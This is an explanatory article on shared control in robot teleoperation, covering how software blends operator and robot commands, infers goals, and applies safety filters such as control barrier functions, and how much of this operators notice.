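# Blended control and safety filters in robot teleoperation: what operators notice of the robot's share

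## What does it mean for an operator and a robot to share a movement?

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance or through an interface such as a joystick or headset. Teleoperators include surgeons, drone pilots, people who run robot arms in space, and people with motor impairments who use a robot arm to eat and drink. In the simplest arrangement, direct control, the robot does only what the person commands. *Exploiting Task Tolerances in Mimicry-based Telemanipulation* (2023) describes this as control without ambiguity. In many other systems, software combines the person's command with a guess at their goal, checks the result against safety limits, and sends the motors a command that may differ from the person's.

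When a person and software both shape a robot's motion during the same task, engineers call it shared autonomy. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a framework that distributes control authority between the two. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues trace an older term, "shared control", to work on space operations at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. "Shared autonomy" appeared nearly twenty years later, also in space robotics. Some researchers have since tried to separate the two terms, but their usage overlaps so much that Hagenow and colleagues treat them as the same.

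### Why designers share control

One reason to share control is that a robot can have more movements to control than the operator's joystick has axes. Placing a gripper at any point and at any tilt means setting six independent quantities, called degrees of freedom: three for position and three for orientation. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) used an arm with seven joints and a joystick with three axes: forward and back, left and right, and a twist for up and down. That leaves no axis for turning the gripper. Their tasks did not need one, but on a task that did, the operator would have to keep switching the stick between moving the gripper and turning it. Software that handles the missing dimensions removes the need to switch. The shortage is much worse with humanoid robots, because a single operator may have to manage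 both hands, the feet and the robot's balance at once (*Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots*, 2023).

The input can also be too coarse, even when it has enough dimensions. Some people steer with muscle signals or brain activity, and the raw signal is often not enough to control the robot by itself. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues give the example of an adult with motor impairments eating dinner with an assistive arm. If the software recognises that the person wants the fork, the person can give fewer and less exact commands.

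Operators still share the movement partly because automation isn't good enough to handle all of it. Hagenow and colleagues judge that even generative robot policies, neural networks that learn to produce actions mostly from human demonstrations, remain brittle in open-ended settings. Collier and colleagues note that operators also often want to keep a sense of control.

Hagenow and colleagues sorted 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 by the main benefit each method offers the person. In 111 of them, the software refines imperfect input. Another 43 aim to reduce the amount of input, 31 to free the person's time, and 10 to let one person direct several robots. The counts are rough because many papers could have gone in more than one group. In the largest group, though, a person typically keeps steering while software alters the result, so the question of what operators notice concerns the mainstream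 of the field.

### From the hand to the motors

Suppose a robot arm stands on a table, with a cup diagonally ahead to the left and a vase straight ahead. The operator pushes the stick forward, and the software interprets this as a request to move straight ahead at 10 centimetres per second. This request is the operator command, which is the motion the person asks for at a given moment, before any software changes it.

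The operator's command can first change in the blend, where the software mixes it with a command of its own. In the set-up of Collier and colleagues, for instance, the software draws a straight line from the gripper to a spot just in front of the object. Arbitration is the rule that decides how much influence each command gets. The simplest rule gives the robot's command a weight between 0, where the operator alone determines the motion, and 1, where the robot does. If the operator pushes forward and the robot's command points diagonally left, both at 10 centimetres per second, equal weights produce a motion about 22 degrees to the left of where the hand pointed, at a little over 9 centimetres per second.

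The safety filter then checks each command and changes any that would lead to a state the designers count as unsafe. Any such change, from a small reduction to full replacement, is called an override. In this example, the filter detects the vase and cuts the forward part of the motion to 4 centimetres per second, leaving the sideways part unchanged. The arm now moves at a little over 5 centimetres per second, about 41 degrees off the operator's heading. The motion the robot receives after filtering is the executed command. Inverse kinematics converts the desired gripper motion into joint motions, and the joint controllers drive the motors.

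In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), the computer read the position of a hand-held device 500 times a second, multiplied it by three, blended it with the position from the robot's own controller, and passed the result to the inverse-kinematics solver. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) combines blending with a safety filter. The filter comes after the blend, at the inverse-kinematics step, so it can trim the robot's contribution as well as the operator's. It uses barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that keep a system inside a safe set.

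In the system that Collier and colleagues built, the blend determines only the direction of the motion. The stick sets the speed, except very close to the goal, and the arm moves only while the operator is using the stick. So even at a weight of 1, when the software alone picks the direction, the arm starts, stops and speeds up with the operator's hand.

### Shared and switched control

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew the standard distinction between shared and traded control in 1978. In their definition, quoted by De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when they do so at different times. Traded control is also called switched control. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) illustrates both with a robot that a remote user drives by joystick.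 In the switched version, the robot drives itself until the user presses a button to take over. In the shared version, the same joystick modifies the robot's path with no handover.

Under switched control, either the operator or the robot controls the movement at any given moment. The operator can still lose track of which one. De Winter and colleagues discuss mode errors, in which a person acts in a way that suits one mode while the machine is in another. But because only one of them is in control at a time, a lamp on the console could show which.

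When the operator and the robot control a movement at the same instant, there is no single answer to who is driving. The 41-degree motion toward the cup came from the hand, the software's guess and the filter together, and the operator saw only the sum. Many combinations can produce the same sum. For example, a weak pull toward something far to the left can bend the path as much as a strong pull toward something slightly to the left. Letting go of the stick doesn't always show who is driving either. In the Collier study, the arm stops when the hand stops, whatever the blending weight.

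Some designs don't have two separate contributions to add up. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (Yousefi, Chen and Sharf, 2023) distinguishes commands that a system combines in parallel, as in a blend, from commands it combines in series. In series, the operator's command is one input among several to the robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and only the policy's output reaches the machine. Anyone asking what fraction of the motion was the operator's would first have to define that fraction.

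Safety filters are hard to classify as shared control. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020) treats replacing an unsafe command as a momentary form of switching. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) reserves "shared control" for tasks that either party could carry out alone under ideal circumstances. A strict reading of that definition excludes many filters, because a layer that can only hold the arm back could not fetch a cup by itself. The classification hardly matters to the operator, though. A takeover that lasts a twentieth of a second in the middle of a push, with no button or announcement, looks like any other kink in the path. And when a filter only trims the command, part of the operator's motion remains, so in practice the two share the movement.

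### Authority, belief and responsibility

Authority here means the power to determine the executed command at a given moment. It can be divided differently for different aspects of the same movement. At a weight of 1 in the Collier system, the operator decides when the arm moves and how fast, while the software determines where it goes. De Winter and colleagues describe a similar split in cars, where a driver may share the steering with a system that applies torque to the wheel while leaving the speed entirely to cruise control.

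Operators judge how much authority they have from what they see, the instructions they were given, and their sense of agency, which is the feeling or judgment of causing and controlling a movement. None of these shows them the actual weight in the blend, so they may feel fully in charge of a motion that software mostly produced. They may also underestimate their control, because an arm that follows the hand exactly, but with a delay, may seem to move on its own.

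An employer, a court or a user manual assigns responsibility from outside the control loop, usually before the work begins, and it does not change with the weight. During a half-second override, the operator may have no authority over the motion but is still responsible for the vase. Abbink, who argues for shared control in the debate that de Winter and colleagues published, says that leaving drivers legally responsible for situations in which automation fails can amount to moral scapegoating. De Winter replies for the other side that serious automation failures are rare and receive formal scrutiny. That is a fair point about frequency, but it doesn't settle who should answer for a motion that the person could not have prevented, or did not know they needed to prevent.

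### How sharing goes unnoticed, and when that matters

Hidden authority sharing is sharing that nobody tells the operator about, or that the operator does not notice while it happens. Even an operator who knows from the manual that the arm assists may not know whether it is assisting now.

Abbink and colleagues propose, as a design principle, that each party should directly perceive how the other is shaping its intent, "without having to wait for controlled system dynamics to reveal the outcome". An ordinary spring-loaded joystick doesn't allow this. The spring pushes back in the same way whatever the arm does, so the operator can only infer the robot's share by watching the arm. The main alternative is haptic shared control, in which the software applies forces to the stick or wheel and the hand can feel a disagreement. But De Winter and colleagues point out that these forces can be too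 weak for a driver to perceive, for example when the driver is already close to the system's target path.

Larger deviations are also easier to notice. A 41-degree deviation is visible on an open table, but an operator can mistake a three-degree one for the wobble of the hand, the angle of the camera or the lag of the arm.

Operators may be least likely to notice the robot's share of a movement when the result is what they wanted. If the software correctly predicts that the operator wants the cup and the gripper arrives there, the operator has no reason to question how it did. *Exploiting Task Tolerances in Mimicry-based Telemanipulation* deliberately uses a similar effect. Its method adjusts only the degrees of freedom that the task leaves open (a pen writes equally well however it is turned about its own axis) to make the motion smoother and more accurate while the user's control still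 feels direct.

Some unnoticed changes do little harm. Software that damps the tremor in a surgeon's hand constantly alters the surgeon's movements, and a surgeon who never thinks about it loses little. Unnoticed changes cause trouble when the operator's next decision depends on whether the operator or the robot produced the last motion.

If the software predicts that an operator is reaching for a cup on the left, it may bend each forward push toward the cup. The operator may mistake the curve for a quirk of the arm and learn to steer around it. When the software then switches its prediction to a fork on the right, the same push curves the other way. Hoegerman and colleagues therefore ask whether the human knows that the robot is reaching for a fork, as well as whether its help is useful.

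Operators may also come to rely on the filter without realizing it. If every close pass by a vase has ended well, the operator may credit their own careful steering when the filter was preventing collisions, and then pass just as close to an object the filter's sensors miss. De Winter and colleagues repeat an old rule from aviation research, that automation "should never be permitted to fail silently". Abbink offers a partial counterexample in the same debate, which is that no driver holds down the accelerator and trusts the emergency brake to stop the car. That seems right for a brake that engages hard and at the last moment. It is less convincing for a filter that makes a small correction on every approach, because the operator never has the alarming experience that would show them the limits of their own skill.

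Operators also learn from how a task turns out, so a mistaken belief about how much of the movement was theirs can affect them after the task ends. Someone who succeeds with unnoticed help has practised steering an assisted arm, and discovers this only when the assistance is off. De Winter raises a related worry about haptic guidance, citing motor-learning research suggesting that physically guiding a movement may hamper learning it. Failure can mislead operators too. An operator who pushed toward the right cup but ended up at the wrong one may decide that their aim was poor and start to overcorrect. The software then has to infer the next goal from commands distorted by its own earlier mistake.

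## How does a robot blend its own command with the operator's?

Many times a second, most systems that blend commands estimate what the operator is trying to reach, compute a command that would take the arm there, set that command's weight, and mix it with the operator's. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa wrote the mixture as (1 − α)U + αP, where U is the user's input, P is the robot's policy and α is the robot's weight, which can change with the situation. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues credit a 2013 paper by Dragan and Srinivasa with showing that many older schemes are blends with a particular choice of α. These include autonomous takeover and the "virtual fixtures" that hold a surgical tool to a set path. Javdani and colleagues attribute blending's popularity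 to its simplicity, low computing requirements and good results.

### Inferring the goal

The software needs a list of candidate goals before it can choose among them. In many systems, a programmer supplies the list. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds the list while it runs, using a depth camera on the robot's wrist. An object detector counts the objects on the table, a clustering algorithm divides the camera's 3D points into that many groups, and the centre of each group becomes a candidate.

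A common approach gives each candidate a probability and updates it after every command with Bayes' rule:

P(g | u₁, …, uₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(u₁ | x₁, g) × … × P(uₜ | xₜ, g)

Here g is a candidate goal, and P(g) is its probability before the operator does anything. At time t, uₜ is the operator's command and xₜ is the gripper's position. Each later factor is the probability that someone who wanted g would push the stick that way from that position. The sign ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1.

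To calculate those factors, designers usually model the operator as noisily rational: if the goal is g, commands that make good progress toward it are likely, and a command's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) makes the probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), with β set to 10. The cost is 0.7 times the angle between the command and the direct line to the goal, plus 0.3 times the deviation from the ideal speed.

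Suppose a cup and a fork start equally likely, and the operator pushes in a direction 20 degrees away from the cup and 40 degrees away from the fork. With angles in radians and speed left out, that push makes the cup 92 percent likely. If β were 1, the cup would be only 56 percent likely. A high β therefore lets the software help sooner, but one slip of the hand can also produce a confident prediction.

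Farhadi and colleagues tuned their model on 1,968 cursor movements with known goals and tested it on 194 others. The model picked the right goal 74.6 percent of the time a quarter of the way along the path, 91.2 percent halfway, and 98.7 percent at three quarters. So a system that committed to its best guess a quarter of the way along would help the operator toward the wrong object about one time in four, even on this simple task.

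Many systems save computation by inferring the operator's goal only from where the arm started and where it is now. Once the robot starts to help, the arm's position is partly the robot's doing, which can corrupt the inference. Javdani and colleagues warn of positive feedback, in which the software predicts that the operator wants a cup, moves the arm toward it, and then counts that movement as further evidence for the cup. They instead compute the probability of each goal from the operator's inputs alone. The robot's help can still distort these estimates, because their model assumes that people steer as if nothing were helping them. An operator who leans right to cancel a pull to the left will look like someone who wants an object on the right.

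### Mixing the two commands

Belsare and colleagues use the simplest robot command, a step straight toward the predicted goal. Farhadi and colleagues generate the command with a neural network trained to make progress, avoid sharp turns and stay clear of obstacles.

Let the first number in a command be forward speed and the second be speed to the left. The operator pushes straight forward at full speed, which is (1, 0). The cup is ahead and to the left, so the robot's command is (0.6, 0.8), which has the same speed but points 53 degrees to the left. With a robot's weight of 0.6, the blend is:

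executed = 0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.76, 0.48)

The arm moves about 32 degrees to the left of where the operator pushed. It also moves at only 90 percent of the speed that both commands specified, because averaging two commands that point in different directions always loses some speed. Collier and colleagues avoided this by blending only the direction and taking the speed from the stick.

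Opposite commands cancel out completely when they are weighted equally. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) blended gamepad commands with those of a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a worded instruction into robot motions. In a simulated test with 14 people, a fixed 50/50 blend succeeded in 44 percent of trials, the same as the gamepad alone, and didn't reduce workload. Zhou and colleagues suspect that these results were due to a task in which people had to push against the model's motion for a long time.

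### Setting the robot's weight

Dragan and Srinivasa distinguished timid from aggressive arbitration, both of which depend on a confidence score for the predicted goal. Under the timid rule, the weight given to the robot's command rises with confidence but levels off below 1, so the operator always keeps some control. Under the aggressive rule, the robot takes over as soon as confidence passes a minimum. In their eight-person study, people clearly preferred the timid rule when the robot was heading for the wrong object.

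Their confidence score was c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the target and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. They also showed how earlier systems fit the same formula. Some systems keep α at 1 for one aspect of the motion and leave the rest to the person. *Affective Shared Autonomy* describes a prosthetic arm that divides the work in roughly this way, with a vision system helping to turn the wrist during the approach and the user carrying out the grasp. Other systems keep α at 0 until a trigger, such as closeness to the goal, switches it to 1.

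The weight can also be constant, as in the 50/50 blend. In *Robot Trajectron V2*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) judge that confidence-based weights generally do better than constant or distance-based ones because they account for uncertainty about the operator's intent. In practice, confidence-based and distance-based weights overlap. Dragan and Srinivasa's confidence score was a distance. Belsare and colleagues calculate confidence as 0.3 times the agreement between the two commands plus 0.7 times a term for closeness to the object, so the score can rise just because the arm is passing near an object.

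Disagreement can set the weight too. Besides the fixed blend, Zhou and colleagues tested a rule based on the angle θ between the two commands:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ))

The robot's weight is close to 1 when the commands agree and close to 0 when they are opposite. It falls abruptly in between, from 0.95 at 60 degrees of disagreement to 0.5 at 90 degrees and 0.05 at 120 degrees. In the cup example, where the commands are 53 degrees apart, this rule would give the robot a weight of 0.97, and the arm would move 52 degrees to the left of the push. An operator who wants a modest correction gets almost none of it until they push nearly across the robot's path, and then suddenly gets most of it. Even so, the rule raised success in simulation from 44 to 75 percent, and seven of the 14 participants ranked it first.

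Some systems give control back to the operator when disagreement passes a threshold. Song, Du and colleagues object that a command beyond the threshold may still be noise, and that designers have no principled way to choose the threshold. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes a system that instead looks for disagreement within the robot's own plans. It computes a separate command for every candidate goal. If those commands point in clearly different directions, for instance to either side of an obstacle, the arm has reached a decision point. Training rewards the system for following the person there and the robot's command elsewhere. This puts the person in charge when a wrong guess would do the most harm, but Oh and colleagues tested it only with simulated operators.

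### When the weight moves and the stick does not

In most of these rules, the robot's weight can change while the operator's command stays the same. For example, a cup is 40 centimetres ahead of the gripper and 20 centimetres to its left. The operator holds the stick straight forward throughout, and the operator's and robot's commands both have a speed of 10 centimetres per second. The robot's weight follows the distance rule, with D set to 50 centimetres and a cap of 0.8.

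| Time | Distance to the cup | Robot's weight | Angle between push and motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 45 cm | 0.11 | 3° |
| 1 s | 36 cm | 0.29 | 9° |
| 2 s | 27 cm | 0.46 | 18° |
| 3 s | 18 cm | 0.64 | 30° |
| 4 s | 9 cm | 0.80 | 45° |

Over four seconds, the robot's command goes from a minor influence to the main one, while nothing changes at the operator's hand. As the arm approaches the cup, the weight on the robot's command rises, which bends the path further toward the cup.

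Here the operator can at least see the path bend. If the cup were straight ahead, they would see no bend, because two identical commands average to the same command at any weight. They would notice the robot's weight only when they wanted the arm to do something else. Suppose they push the stick 90 degrees to the right while the robot's command still points forward. The arm turns 84 degrees early in the reach, when the robot's weight is 0.1, but only 14 degrees late in the reach, when the weight is 0.8. An operator who has had no reason to correct the arm until late in the reach has had no chance to learn that the stick now turns it less.

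Farhadi and colleagues measured a rise of this kind in their system, BRACE. A neural network sets the robot's weight based on the surroundings and the probability of each candidate goal. Twelve people used BRACE to steer a cursor on a screen. The robot's weight averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement, when the goal was least certain, and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. It went above 0.8 near obstacles and in narrow gaps, and stayed below 0.3 in open space and where the goal was ambiguous. The participants could see how much the robot was helping because the screen displayed the current amount of help, along with the predicted goal.

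Operators reached the target in 98.3 percent of trials with BRACE and 72.1 percent without help. When they set the weight themselves, they succeeded in 86.8 percent and took longer (4.5 seconds against 3.3). Adjusting a second control during such a short movement probably slowed them down, so I would not generalize this result to all adjustable help.

Farhadi and colleagues also offer a proof that the best weight falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as obstacles close in. The obstacle result follows almost directly from their assumption that help becomes more valuable as space gets tighter.

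Belsare and colleagues cap the robot's weight at 0.8 so that the operator always keeps some control. At the cap, the operator's share is only a fifth, so a full push directly against the robot's command just slows the arm to 60 percent of its speed. The cap therefore protects the operator only when combined with a rule that responds to resistance. In their system, pushing back lowers the confidence score. With the gripper next to the object, a push straight toward it gives a score of about 1, and a push straight away gives about 0.4.

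When the operator lets go of the stick, the arm stops in the Collier system but not in some others. In the Belsare system, it keeps moving toward the predicted object, and Zhou and colleagues set the weight of the robot's command to 1 as soon as the operator's input drops to almost nothing. An operator who pauses to think then hands the whole movement to the robot, although the arm's continued motion makes the robot's share clear.

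The gripper can have its own arbitration rules. In Zhou's real-robot tests, when the user opened or closed the gripper, the model could reverse that choice only after five seconds.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Blends of this kind usually provide help only once the prediction is confident, which sometimes takes a long time. Javdani and colleagues tested one in a feeding task, in which people steered a fork on a robot arm to one of three bites of food. The prediction was confident enough for the blend to help only 31 percent of the time, and the first help came after 29.4 seconds on average.

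Their alternative, hindsight optimization, doesn't commit to one goal. For each motion a that the robot could add, the software computes the expected cost over all the candidates:

Q(a) = Σ P(g) × Q_g(x, u, a)

Q_g is the cost of making that motion now, given the gripper's position x and the operator's command u, and then acting as well as possible for goal g. The robot chooses the motion with the lowest total. The name comes from the simplifying assumption that the true goal will become known right after the current step. This is too optimistic, but it makes the problem easy enough to solve 50 times a second. It also means the robot never makes a move just to find out what the operator wants. Javdani and colleagues think this suits teleoperation, because the operator keeps supplying information anyway.

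If two bites lie ahead, one slightly left and one slightly right, the robot moves forward even when each is equally likely, because moving forward brings the fork closer to both. If the fork is directly between them, the robot's leftward and rightward commands cancel, and it waits for the operator to steer toward one. In the feeding task, the method turned the fork and brought it closer to all three bites at once, which participants described as the most useful part of the help.

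In the version that Javdani and colleagues tested, the arm moves at the sum of the operator's commanded velocity and the robot's, so the operator's input keeps its full effect and there is no weighting of the robot's command to display or cap. But the arm also moves when the operator's hand is still, and the help starts immediately, so the operator has no period of unassisted control to compare it with. In the simpler of the two user studies, people finished faster with this method than with a blend but felt less in control.

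### Operator input as information

Yousefi and colleagues use the term "policy shaping" for designs that combine commands in series, with the operator's command as an input to the robot's policy. They include hindsight optimization in this category. They read earlier studies as showing that policy shaping avoids some faults of blending but needs more computing and leaves users less comfortable.

Reddy and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an assistant of this kind by trial and error, with success at the task as the reward. Its neural network receives the operator's input and observations of the scene, and estimates the value of each available action. The assistant discards actions that score below a threshold and executes whichever remaining action is closest to the operator's command. The command therefore goes through unchanged unless it scores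 below the threshold. The operator may have full control for most of a task and lose it abruptly at scattered moments. The network infers the operator's goal only implicitly, so there is no predicted goal to display on a screen.

Other learned assistants add a correction to the operator's command. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes one for delicate assembly work. Users had higher success rates with it than with direct control. In one task, it steadies the gripper in a good position above a peg and leaves the user to decide when to grasp, which may make it easy to overlook that software did much of the aiming.

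### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates realistic samples by removing random noise a little at a time. In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained one on demonstrations of good control. At each step, their system adds noise to the operator's command and then has the model remove it. This pulls the command toward what the demonstrators did in that situation, and it doesn't require a list of goals.

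A setting called the forward diffusion ratio controls how much noise is added to the operator's command. At 0 the command comes back unchanged, and at 1 the noise erases it, leaving a plausible action unrelated to the operator's input. A fixed ratio doesn't produce a fixed amount of correction, even though it resembles a weight on the robot's command. At moderate settings, a command that already resembles the demonstrations changes little, while an unusual one changes a lot. A skilled operator and a clumsy one could therefore get very different amounts of help from the same setting.

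The added noise is random, so the same command can produce different motions. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *FlashBack* that fresh noise at each step can move the result toward an action the operator did not intend. Their method treats the operator's command as if it were already noisy and cleans it in a single calculation, without adding random noise. In a simulated Moon landing, this took about 1 to 2 milliseconds per command, compared with 10 to 19 for the older method.

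Sun and colleagues ran these landings with simulated pilots. One pilot, which sometimes acted at random, landed safely 26 percent of the time alone, 56 percent with the older method and 85 percent with the new one. For a pilot that was too gentle on the controls, the older method did better, with 93 percent safe landings against 80 percent for the new one. Repeatable corrections ought to be easier for a person to learn and anticipate, but tests with simulated pilots can't show whether they are.

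### Vision-language-action models

Zhou and colleagues mix the operator's command with the finished output of a vision-language-action model. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the operator's command while the model is still calculating its output. It treats the stick input as an imprecise measurement of the motion the operator intends and combines it with the motions to which the model assigns high probability.

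In the simplest case, this is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the robot's command and the operator's. Suppose the model's likely motions cluster around a single command with variance s², and the software assumes the stick measures the person's intention with variance v. The best estimate then gives the robot's command a weight of α = v / (v + s²). If the designer assumes the stick's variance is three times the model's, the robot's weight is 0.75. The assumed precision of the stick therefore also determines how much authority the operator has.

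The methods differ when the model has several good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Averaging the two can send the robot straight into the obstacle. Assistron steers the model's calculation toward motions that fit the operator's push. When people used it to put a toy grape in a drawer, the arm took shorter paths than with a linear blend or the joystick alone. Song, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the operator wants something within the model's usual range of behaviour. Outside that range, the model's commands may conflict with the operator's.

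Assistron also makes some of the sharing visible. The model moves the arm alone until a camera-based detector finds that contact with an object is near and the model is about to open or close the gripper. The system then hands the delicate part to the operator and announces the change on the screen and through the joystick. The operator can also step in at any time by moving the stick. In the shared mode, the model still shapes every command, but the notices of the mode change don't show the operator by how much.

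*I See What You Want* (2026) uses a handover instead of blending. The operator starts a task by teleoperation, and software infers the task from images of that stretch. At the handover, the software passes the inferred task as an instruction in words to a vision-language-action model, which finishes the job. A display could easily announce the handover, but the instruction is harder for the operator to check because they never gave it.

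## How does a safety filter change the operator's command?

Both a blended command and an operator's own command can drive the arm into a shelf. To prevent this, a safety filter has to predict the arm's motion, because an arm that has not hit anything yet may already be moving too fast to stop in time.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no braking can prevent the crash. They separate the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the rule now, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the controls can keep obeying it. A robot arm moving toward a wall at speed v, with a maximum braking rate a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 0.3 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second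 squared, that is 4.5 centimetres. An arm 3 centimetres from the wall at that speed is still in the constraint set but outside the safe set.

### Stepping in at the last moment

A last-resort filter passes every command until the robot reaches the boundary of the safe set, then replaces the command with a fallback such as full braking. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a switch that depends on V, the smallest safety margin the robot would ever have if it acted as safely as possible from now on. The operator has full control while V is above zero, and the fallback takes over when V reaches zero, whatever the operator is doing.

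In the wall example, the arm moves at its full speed of 0.3 metres per second until it is 4.5 centimetres from the wall, then stops within 0.3 seconds. The operator, whose hand has not moved, experiences a jolt.

After a safety filter intervenes, its effect on the operator's command depends on how it returns control. Hobbs and colleagues call a filter unlatched if it releases control as soon as the danger condition clears, and latched if it waits for a separate release condition. If the operator keeps pushing against an unlatched filter, the arm may brake, move and brake again. With a latched filter, the stick does nothing until the release condition is met. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters is latched. It rolls the wings level, pulls up, and holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

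### Slowing down on the way

A control barrier function filter starts earlier and acts more gently. Let h be the safety margin, here the distance to the wall. The filter picks the command closest to the operator's that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −κh

The filter lets the safety margin h shrink no faster than κh, where κ is a constant. For example, if h is the arm's distance from a wall in metres and κ is 2 per second, the arm can approach the wall at no more than 2h metres per second. The filter leaves a command to move toward the wall at 0.3 metres per second unchanged when the arm is more than 0.15 metres away, but cuts it to 0.10 metres per second when the arm is 0.05 metres away.

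Suppose the operator keeps a steady push on the stick. Half a second after the filter starts to act, the arm is 5.5 centimetres from the wall and moving at 0.11 metres per second. After a full second, it is 2 centimetres away and moving at 0.04 metres per second. In theory, the arm keeps slowing without a jolt and never reaches the wall.

A larger κ leaves the operator at full speed for longer but requires harder braking. With κ at 2, the braking peaks at 0.6 metres per second squared, which this arm can manage. With κ at 10, the filter would not act until the arm was 3 centimetres away, but the arm needs 4.5 centimetres to stop. The simple rule fails here because it assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for motor torques that accounts for both approach speed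 and distance.

Oh and colleagues point out that the gentler barrier filter generally protects a smaller safe set than the largest one possible, so it blocks some moves that would have been safe. To block fewer of them, they trained a neural network to estimate the safety margin from experience in a car-racing simulator, and built the barrier from that estimate. Drivers felt more in control with this filter than with one that intervenes only as a last resort.

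### Sliding and stopping

In two dimensions, the barrier filter removes only the excess motion toward the wall. If n is an arrow of length 1 pointing at the wall and u is the operator command, the executed command is

u − max(0, n·u − κh) n

where n·u is the speed toward the wall. Say the operator pushes diagonally, at 0.3 metres per second toward the wall and 0.3 along it. At 5 centimetres, the filter cuts the first part to 0.10 and leaves the second alone. The arm was moving at 45 degrees to the wall and now moves at 18. As it gets closer, it ends up sliding along the surface. An operator who isn't thinking about the wall sees the hand drift sideways.

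The arm can also stop where nothing seems to block it. Suppose the operator steers toward a cup behind a wide box. The hand slides along the front of the box to the point nearest the cup, where the command points straight into the box, and stays there. The filter does not plan paths, so it does not take the hand around the box. Mohnot and colleagues cite earlier work showing that barrier filters can leave a system stuck short of a target even when the target itself is safe.

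The reason for a stop can be hard to see because the filter works with simplified, padded shapes. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), the obstacle was a box 10 centimetres wide, 10 deep and 6 high. The filter treated it as a ball with a radius of 11.5 centimetres, which extends 6.5 centimetres beyond the middle of each side. It treated the robot's hand as a ball too. An operator watching through a headset could see clear space between the hand and the box while the filter registered contact. The limit may also apply to an elbow the operator is not watching.

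### Why the filter comes after the blend

When a pole is straight ahead of the gripper, the operator might steer forward and to the left to pass it, while the robot's command goes forward and to the right. Either command would be safe on its own, but blending them with equal weights cancels the sideways parts and drives the arm straight at the pole.

The safe set is not convex, which means that a straight line between two safe points can pass through unsafe ones. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) found this problem by using software to search simulated scenes for failures. They placed an obstacle between the robot and its goal and varied the sideways positions of both. The blend caused collisions even when the simulated person steered almost perfectly, because the two inputs sometimes pointed to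 opposite sides of the obstacle.

Filtering each command separately before mixing them does not always keep the result safe. It works for a weighted average of velocities under the barrier rule above, because if neither command approaches the pole too fast, their average doesn't either. But some systems add the commands. At 5 centimetres from the wall, where the limit is 0.10 metres per second, operator and robot commands of 0.08 would each pass, but their sum of 0.16 would be too fast. In *A Safety and Passivity Filter for Robot Teleoperation Systems*, Notomista and Cai (2021) add the operator's input to an automatic controller's and filter the total.

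Other systems average positions. The one in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* blends the operator's target position for the gripper with the robot's. If the two targets are on opposite sides of a pole, their midpoint can be inside it. BarrierIK, the system's filter, searches for joint angles that bring the gripper close to the blended target without breaking the safety conditions. For each obstacle, h is the shortest distance from any part of the arm, minus a safety margin. In each step, h may shrink by at most γh + βh³, where γ and β are settings. The cubed term loosens the limit far from the obstacle and has little effect close to it. BarrierIK also keeps each joint within its range and avoids postures in which the arm can barely move in some direction.

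Collisions still occurred in simulation, partly because the solver works in discrete steps and approximates the conditions within each one. On a path designed to graze a shelf-like frame, BarrierIK averaged 16.8 collisions per run, compared with 19.3 for a solver that only penalised closeness to obstacles and 44.1 for one that ignored them. BarrierIK's joint motion was much jerkier than the penalty solver's when obstacles moved. Ten people also steered a simulated arm through clutter in virtual reality. Assistance tended to increase collisions when no barrier filter followed the blend, as expected from the pole example, but the group was too small for the result to be conclusive.

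### Which layer changed the motion?

An operator who sees the arm deviate cannot tell from the motion alone whether the blend or the filter caused it. Suppose the operator pushes forward and left at 0.10 metres per second in each direction, and the arm moves left at 0.10 but forward at only 0.05. An equal blend with a robot command to move only left, at 0.10, would produce this motion, but so would a filter acting alone with κ at 2 and a wall 2.5 centimetres ahead.

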